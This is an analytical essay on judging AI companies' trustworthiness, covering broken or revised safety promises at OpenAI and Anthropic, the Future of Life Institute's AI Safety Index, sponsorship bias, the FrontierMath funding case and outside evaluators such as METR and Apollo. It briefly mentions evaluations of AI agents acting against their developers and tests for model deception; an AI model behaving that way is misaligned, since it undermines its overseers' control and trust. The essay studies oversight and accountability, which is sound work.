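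To show how it treats its researchers' papers, a company would have to publish numbers, much as a reader of MIRI's fundraiser proposed. Each year it could report how many papers its researchers submitted for approval, how many it delayed and for how long, how many it refused, and whether the reason was safety, competition or something else. It could also report how many of the refused papers had results unfavourable to its own products. If it refused 5% of the favourable papers and 40% of the unfavourable ones, readers could reasonably suspect suppression without seeing any of the papers. A company that was suppressing research would be unlikely to volunteer these figures, and might classify papers dishonestly if it were required to report them, so an outsider would need to check a sample.

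## Promises compared with conduct

Outsiders who can't see an organisation's internal work can still check whether it keeps its public promises. Promises are easier to check than stated priorities. A laboratory that says it worries most about deception can spend its money in many ways without contradicting itself, but if it promises a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, it has to provide that amount to keep the promise. In practice, checking is harder than this example suggests, largely because people remember promises as simpler and firmer than they were.

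### The promise test

An evaluator first needs the exact words of a promise, its date and the name of whoever spoke for the organisation. Journalists and critics shorten promises, often leaving out the conditions. An archived copy is better than the current web page, which the organisation may have edited.

The next step is to write down what would count as breaking the promise, before looking at what the organisation did. No conduct would clearly break a promise to "take safety seriously", so that promise can't be checked against conduct. If an organisation promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it, a single untested release would break the promise.

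The evaluator then looks for the conduct, with dates, asks the organisation for its side of the story, and decides what happened:

- Broken promise: the organisation acted against the words while they still stood.
- Announced revision: it told people that it was changing or withdrawing the promise before it acted differently.
- Quiet revision: it changed the text and told nobody.
- Impression: somebody came away believing in a promise that the organisation never put in writing.

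A broken promise counts against an organisation's sincerity, or at least against its leaders' ability to deliver what they announce. Openly revising a promise needn't be dishonest, but it lowers the value of the organisation's next promise, because everyone has seen what it takes to make the leaders withdraw one. The announcement also does little to help someone who took a job there because of the original promise. If people only had the impression that a promise was made, the main questions are who created that impression and whether the organisation benefited from it.

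Comparing promises with conduct is unfair in one respect, because only organisations that make specific promises can break them. Suppose one company makes 20 checkable promises and breaks three, while its rival makes none. A list of broken promises will make the first company look worse, even though it kept 17. An evaluator should therefore count kept promises too, which critics seldom do.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

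In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the 20%. These sources said the company's leadership had repeatedly turned down requests for the specialised chips the team needed, and that the team's total budget had never come close to the promised share.

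OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and had 400 a year later. The pledge would cover 20 units. A critic who used the later total would calculate 80, and would be accusing OpenAI of withholding 60 units it had never promised.

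The timetable was also unclear. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI had never established whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years. Tech Brew, relaying an investigation by the New Yorker, reported that the team received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is below even the 5% reading, unless the share was measured against a later, larger total. The total would have had to grow at least 2.5-fold from its July 2023 level for a 2% share to match 5% of the original figure, or at least fivefold for a 1% share.

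The wording also didn't rule out the possibility that OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, so this defence depends on whether alignment researchers elsewhere in the company received the chips instead. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply doesn't help the defence, though one confused press officer's answer is weak evidence about where the chips went.

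OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. When Leike complained publicly about a shortage of computing power as he left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he didn't address the promised 20%.

Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry at losing an internal fight. All six were familiar with the same small team, so they can't be counted as six independent witnesses. But their claim is specific, and OpenAI could refute it by publishing a single figure. OpenAI probably broke its promise, although the timetable was too vague to tell by how much it fell short. One more sentence in the original announcement, giving an amount for each year and naming someone to confirm it, would have prevented most of the argument.

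### Anthropic and the frontier

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and said it needed advanced models to do safety research on them. Many people who followed the company came to believe it had also promised not to push the frontier of capability, meaning it would not release a model clearly better than any its rivals had released. In November 2025 a critic published a long argument that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed, and put this supposed promise near the top of the grievances.

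The evidence for the promise comes mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from talking to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked to Amodei in October 2022 and similarly understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones. The critic reported that the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression.

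Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In March 2023 it wrote that it had held back its first Claude model the year before, and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. That month Amodei said on a podcast that he didn't think "we" should be racing ahead or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. The first statement describes a past decision and the second gives an opinion, so neither commits Anthropic to anything.

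In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. One commenter doubted that the release had meaningfully advanced the frontier and saw mostly marketing hype. Another argued that a company that advertises the smartest model on the market can hardly defend itself later by saying that the model wasn't so smart. The dispute soon lost its importance because later Claude models have routinely pushed the frontier. The remaining question is whether Anthropic ever promised not to push it.

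Critics complained in 2024 that Anthropic itself had not clarified whether it had committed to holding back, and most of the answers came from individual employees. One, who had studied Anthropic's strategy before joining, never got the impression that it would stay behind and understood the plan as thinking carefully about when to release models. Others said in conversation that holding back might have been a practical priority a couple of years earlier, but was never an explicit commitment.

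Several explanations could reconcile these accounts. The investors may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise. Amodei may have expressed himself badly, changed his mind later, or chosen words that would reassure an investor without binding the company. One forum member rightly argued that even the innocent explanations were serious, because someone raising large sums to build a dangerous technology shouldn't leave an important backer with a false belief, even by accident.

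An unwritten promise can also be interpreted to allow almost any conduct. One reader thought Amodei must have lied to somebody if he had told other investors he hoped for an unbeatable lead. Another replied that the two statements were compatible, because a company could be far ahead internally while selling a weaker model to the public. Nobody could settle the point because there was no text to consult.

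The critic's own article shows how unreliable such evidence can become. It originally quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in early 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. A reader pointed out that the quotation was someone else's recollection of a conversation. The critic checked, removed the quotation and apologised. Another reader remembered an employee saying that Anthropic intended to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, and said the employee had later denied it.

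Other commenters disputed the whole approach. One alignment researcher, who disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, said that "untrustworthy" was too crude a charge. He argued that critics should compare Anthropic with a named standard or with other AI companies. An Anthropic employee wrote that he had a lot of private information pointing in very different directions, and that several of the claims came from people he knew had lied about the company. Another reader replied that outsiders couldn't evaluate this, and that the employee was in effect asking them to defer to his judgement. The employee may well have been telling the truth, but his word alone couldn't settle an argument about whether to believe Anthropic.

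The most damaging comment came from a researcher who thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but believed its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Because he approved of the outcome, he had less reason than most to criticise how Anthropic reached it.

The critic also argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning about the world, their changes of mind should resemble a random walk, with some towards caution and others away from it. Instead, the critic said, they consistently moved towards behaving like a less responsible company. If six changes were independent and each equally likely to go either way, all six would go towards less caution only one time in 64. But if a single development such as tougher competition drove all six, the chance would be closer to one in two. A critic who searches for moves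 away from caution will also find mostly those. A full list of Anthropic's changes, including any that made its rules stricter, would test the argument much better.

On the written evidence, this was an impression, not a broken promise. It still counts somewhat against Anthropic, because several well-placed people formed much the same impression and the company benefited from their goodwill. An investor or recruit who hears such an assurance should ask for it in writing, since a refusal would show that it wasn't a commitment.

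### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to one employee, by March 2024 Anthropic had replaced its looser strategy with written rules and would build and release models only within them. These rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, packages of safeguards that the company must have in place when its models reach certain capabilities.

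GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its safety procedures. The word "implicitly" is unusual in a pledge, but it is clear enough that Anthropic would have broken this one by continuing to train more powerful models without the required safeguards.

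On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer contained the pledge. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had dropped the pledge because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in two years of using it. The new version was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of those reports, plus an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

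Anthropic announced this change and gave its reasons, so it was a revision. To show a broken promise, a critic would need to find a model that Anthropic trained in breach of the clause while it was in force. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely nevertheless think it broke its commitments, and some of them now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

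Critics of Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause have a good argument. Such a pledge only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. If tougher competition was enough to make it withdraw the pledge, the pledge was never going to restrain it in the situation people wanted it for.

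An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The employee admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it means the promise was weaker from the start than many readers thought. Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading for more than two years.

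The November 2025 critic had already found changes that Anthropic made more quietly. A 2023 version committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Later versions left this out, and the critic found no mention of the removal in the list of changes. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in October 2024 but acknowledged the removal only in the notes to the following version, as if the change had just happened.

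These changes got far less attention than the one in 2026, but they count more heavily against Anthropic's candour. The financial change was also an early warning, since a company that no longer plans for the cost of a pause will find it harder to carry one out. Anthropic now keeps a dated list of versions, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, including 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves to see exactly what was removed.

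Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to pause, but only if several well-funded companies in different countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify. They didn't define what would trigger the pause or who would decide. No company could break such a promise on its own, so it fails the second step of the test.

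### How the AI Safety Index works

Checking one promise properly can take days, and few donors or officials will do it for nine companies. Scorecards are meant to save them this work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its Index since November 2024. The fourth edition, dated Summer 2026, came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. The Institute describes the Index as biannual, and last year's winter edition appeared in December.

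The Future of Life Institute chose 37 indicators and grouped them into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports on each company. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

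Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, then graded the companies from A+ to F on the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain. For example, if three reviewers gave a company a C (2.0), a B- (2.7) and a D (1.0) for governance, its governance score would be 1.9. The Institute then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

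| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

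Accounts of these results differ partly because the Institute's own report is inconsistent. Its table gives OpenAI a C, but a sentence in the text gives it a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also gives a C. The C is consistent with the other grades, because the Institute seems to award a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Had it rounded to the nearest letter, OpenAI would have got a C+ and Anthropic a B-, so readers are better off with the numerical scores. The report also says that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, which is true but generous, since the best grade was a D+.

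The existential safety domain covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy, and placed them above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The overall average can hide weakness in this domain. A company with a B in the other five domains and an F in this one would score 2.5, ahead of every company except Anthropic. The domain grade is therefore a better starting point for readers mainly worried about catastrophe.

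The reviewers sometimes compared promises with conduct. They thought Meta's policy on whistleblowers was reasonable on paper, for instance, but marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group.

But the Index's safety framework domain mostly measures how good a company's current document is, so the Index is not a record of promises kept and broken. Anthropic's framework remains the most detailed and got the best grade, a B-, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Companies with no framework of their own got a D- or an F. Grading this way at least avoids the unfairness of counting only broken promises, which would favour companies that never made any.

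### Why scorecards rank companies differently

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It looks at how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute used these four headings for one domain of its AI Safety Index, but its own reviewers did the grading. In that domain xAI got a D, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although it finished behind both overall. A scorecard of frameworks alone can therefore rank xAI higher than the full Index does, and both can be accurate because they measure different things.

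Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and who uses them. In its first edition, in October 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored highest, with 54 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4 with 48 and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 36. The Future of Life Institute ranked the same companies in the reverse order in 2026. The gap of nearly three years explains some of the difference, but Meta had also released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Releasing a model this way earns points for transparency because it makes many facts about the model public, but it earns none for preventing misuse, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

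Agreement between scorecards is weaker confirmation than one might expect, because they can share sources. The Future of Life Institute used evidence that SaferAI had gathered, and it took much of its information about companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by Zach Stein-Perlman. It credits both, but an error in either source could still appear in two scorecards, and a reader might mistake the second for independent support.

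### Disclosure and safety

The most common objection to scorecards is that they reward companies for talking about safety. The Future of Life Institute largely accepts this. It says it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Averaging the five letter grades other than information sharing gives some idea of the size of the problem. Anthropic then scores about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0. The only change in the order of the nine companies is that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai. This is only modestly reassuring, because reviewers also relied on disclosure to grade frameworks, governance and most of the rest.

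The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to reveal, since it draws on outside tests of their models and on reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in this domain, well ahead of Meta's D-, so Meta's fourth place overall comes from the domains in which a company can earn credit with documents. The outside tests also have problems, as Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability.

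One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten information sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is far too little to explain Anthropic's lead, but it is more than the 0.01 between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. It would also have lifted xAI from 0.65 to just over the 0.7 needed for a D-. Companies may be replying more often only because they have noticed that replies earn marks, though Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that they care".

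Disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to reveal how outside testing fitted in with its own use of a model. It admitted that outside testers finished some tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and the reviewers criticised it for this. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but they had said nothing that a reviewer could quote. A scorecard designed to encourage candour would give the lowest possible mark to companies that don't disclose such information.

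### The Institute as campaigner

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about the dangers for years, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" on the institute's web page. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for regulation.

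If all the reviewers are stricter than most experts would be, every company's grade will be too low, but the order should stay about the same. Anthropic's lead over Meta is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that Anthropic deserves a D+ for existential safety. The Institute says it picked reviewers with no conflicts of interest. That guards against financial bias better than against bias from strong beliefs, because someone who has spent years warning that companies are reckless would find it awkward to give one of them an A.

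The choice of indicators is a more serious problem because it can change how the companies rank. Companies get credit if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing them down. Someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated would count this in Mistral's favour. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The Institute organised that statement, so here it is marking companies on whether they joined its own campaign.

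Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Mistral is partly right, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is hardly possible once users have the model on their own computers. But this can't explain most of Mistral's score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release models for download and scored much better on current harms. Mistral had also published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey, neither of which depends on how it distributes its models.

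The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which probably helps them be blunt but also prevents anyone from checking whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the others. Publishing the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest for each company in each domain, would show readers how much the seven reviewers, who have fairly similar worries, agreed.

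## Funding, access and independence

The Future of Life Institute can grade a company that ignores its survey, because much of the evidence it uses is public. Outside evaluators can rarely work without a company's cooperation, because they need its permission to test a model before release. They also need funding, and their researchers may later want jobs at the company.

Money, access and job prospects can each create a conflict of interest, which is a reason to prefer one finding over another regardless of which is true. Such conflicts can bias the work of people who never write a false sentence, so pointing one out is not an accusation of lying, though people often hear it as one.

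### How honest research becomes biased

Suppose a company pays a laboratory to run 100 safety tests on its model, which would pass half of them if scored correctly. Bugs in the laboratory's code reverse one result in ten, producing five false failures and five false passes. The researchers write up passes without further checks, but a failure means an awkward conversation with their client, so they first go back through the code and fix any bug they find. They correct all five false failures and none of the false passes. Every correction is right, but they report 55 passes instead of 50.

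Access works differently because the company can choose whom to let in. If ten honest groups ask to test a model and the company picks the four that seem least alarmed about AI, the published evaluations can be milder than the field's opinion without anyone changing their mind. The groups that get in also learn more about the company's systems, which makes them the obvious choice next time.

Job prospects can affect researchers' independence because evaluators and AI companies hire the same people. METR competes directly with the companies for staff, as its founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. Without hiding anything, a researcher who might apply to one of those companies in two years may choose a less contentious subject, or describe a bad result in terms that a future colleague would consider fair.

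Dependence on funders can also push an evaluator towards alarm. If its donors fear a catastrophe, it may check reassuring results more carefully than frightening ones, and so miss more of the errors that exaggerate the danger.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a review of 75 papers by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the comparisons drew on more than 8,000 trials. Two assessors selected the papers and extracted the data, and the team asked the original researchers for unpublished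 figures.

The results are risk ratios, meaning how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (company-sponsored against other studies) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
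| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who received which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms. We can learn almost nothing from the harms figure, because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for transparency in medical research, summarised the review as showing that company studies routinely find fewer harms, but the four papers behind the harms figure can't support that claim.

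The company-sponsored studies looked at least as well conducted as the others. They did better on blinding, and the reviewers found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Yet the results favoured the sponsors more often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was a bias that standard quality checks don't detect. It may come from earlier decisions, such as which question to ask. The last row of the table also suggests that it is worth reading the numbers before the conclusion in any sponsored research.

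Readers can't tell from a risk ratio alone how far to discount a sponsored result, because the same ratio can result from biased studies or from companies picking better drugs to test. Suppose that half of new drugs work, and that independent studies give favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't (these figures are invented). Independent studies then give favourable results for 60% of all drugs, and a drug with a favourable result has a 75% chance of working. With a risk ratio of 1.27, sponsored studies give favourable results for about 76% of drugs. If the extra favourable results all go to drugs that don't work, a drug with a favourable sponsored result has only a 59% chance of working. If companies are instead better at picking drugs to test, the chance is 91%. Lundh and colleagues lean towards bias as the explanation.

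*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the equivalent risk ratio is only about 1.15, compared with Cochrane's 1.27. Trials also tend to become highly cited because the treatment worked, so neither percentage describes ordinary trials.

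There are several reasons not to apply Cochrane's 1.27 to AI safety. Most clinical trials declare their funding, and trials of the same kind of drug are often similar enough to pool. Evaluations of AI models are fewer and vary much more. An independent comparison group would also be hard to find. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. If the "independent" researchers have some of the same ties, comparing them with company researchers will understate the bias.

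It is also unclear which result an AI company wants, whereas a drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company may welcome a finding that its model is dangerously capable, because that also implies the model is powerful. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that company leaders talk up the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. Much safety research also resembles laboratory science more than clinical trials, and less is known about how company funding affects laboratory science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges this gap but calls the available evidence "not reassuring".

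The finding about methods probably applies to AI safety research too. A donor who asks a professor to check an evaluator's code and statistics will learn something useful, but can't conclude from that that the sponsor had no influence.

### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. No earlier model could solve more than 2% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper at the same time, adding a footnote that thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Until then the public hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

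In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into online editing tools, in case they leaked. The contractor thought most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the tests. The contractor also believed that some of the paper's named authors didn't know OpenAI had paid for the work.

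Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore use most of the benchmark to prepare its models, while its rivals couldn't. Epoch didn't give a price, but one forum reader estimated from its job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

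The contract also required Epoch to get permission before saying publicly that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said at first that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later added that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told only some of the mathematicians this, without naming OpenAI. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI to contributors, but Epoch could still have told the many who didn't know that a company was sponsoring the work.

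Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI about its use of the problems and had received no answer when it published. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it tested the model on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Besiroglu had written as if Epoch already had a set of such problems, but Glazer said it was still being developed, so Epoch couldn't have used a finished set to check OpenAI's record when it was announced.

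As several readers of the forum post noticed, a company that promises not to train on a benchmark's problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose each of 20 versions would solve 20% of such problems on average. If the company tests them all on 250 problems and announces the best score, that score will be around 25% by luck alone. Frequent testing also shows which changes to a model really help, which is more useful to the company than a lucky score. Some contributors may have thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and would have minded that their work was helping OpenAI build a more capable model.

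Fifty unseen problems are a limited safeguard. A model with a true success rate of 25% will usually score between 13% and 37% on a set that small. If a model had memorised the answers to the other 250 problems, it would score far below its published result on the unseen ones, which would reveal the memorisation, but nobody would detect an advantage of five percentage points. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it and people often train on data without noticing.

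The forum post contained no evidence that OpenAI had cheated. But the lack of openness harmed contributors, who couldn't make an informed choice, and misled readers of the December announcement, who thought the test was independent. Besiroglu called it a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness a non-negotiable condition of the contract. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access to data before they started, and to tell the public without waiting to be asked.

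Finding out who pays Epoch has since become much easier. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two further contracts with OpenAI in 2026, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says it looks for partners who will leave it full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The page gives amounts for nearly all donations but none for contracts, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from AI companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has provided about $47.8 million since 2022, more than 95% of the listed donations with amounts. Epoch, which describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Few organisations in the field disclose this much, and those that disclose less may have just as many conflicts.

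### What evaluators accept from companies

Outside evaluators disagree about whether to accept money from AI companies. METR relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

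Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that evaluation should develop into a normal industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research. These rules are sensible, but the published norms don't settle whether a client may edit or delay a report.

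A fee that doesn't depend on the outcome protects the independence of a single evaluation, but a client who dislikes the report can hire someone else for the next one. METR avoids this financial pressure by refusing payment, though a company that dislikes its report can still decline to give it access next time. An evaluator that took no money from companies and didn't need their cooperation would be more independent still, but it could test only publicly available models.

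METR's terms with AI developers have improved a good deal since its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should say it had "audited" those models, because the work was informal and confidential, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it had too little access for a proper evaluation.

In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and saw non-public information about how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they "had no editorial control" (quoted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*).

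METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a good practice because a company can still keep information secret, but can't easily stop the evaluator from telling readers that something important is missing. Readers do have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

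The companies took part voluntarily, which creates a selection effect. A company with something to hide has the most reason to decline, and no report will then describe what it is hiding. METR also keeps some information private. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's policy of sorting information, including information about its funding and its relationships with companies, into six levels from public to strictly limited. METR needs such a policy because no company would show its unreleased models to people who might disclose what they saw, but it means that readers can't assume they know everything about those relationships.

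### The case against outside evaluations

Some critics think better terms wouldn't solve the problem. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations mostly benefit the companies being evaluated. The adviser names three evaluators: METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute.

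Apollo, in explaining how its work reduces risk, assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action when the results are worrying. The critic says no such regulations exist, and knows of no company that has had to block, delay or limit a model because of an outside evaluation. The critic therefore argues that people who might have campaigned for laws are instead running tests that companies can ignore.

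The critic also objects that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The critic thinks companies should instead have to show that their work is safe, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The AI Security Institute says its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe, but a company can still mention in a press release that the Institute tested its model.

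Finally, the critic denies that the evaluators are independent. AI companies decide who gets access to their models, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Several of the evaluators' leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and two of Apollo's co-founders left for an AI start-up. The critic reports that insiders said they couldn't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. This would be the most serious charge if anyone could check it, but the insiders are anonymous and the critic doesn't say how many there were.

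The critic has a conflict of interest too, and discloses it. The article ends by suggesting that people who fund evaluators consider ControlAI instead.

Several readers defended the evaluators in the discussion below the article. One pointed to existing regulations, including the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas, and said that evaluators' work had often helped such laws pass. Another added that the code of practice under the EU's act requires outside evaluations for the most serious risks. These examples disprove the claim that there are no regulations, but neither reader named a model that an outside evaluation had stopped.

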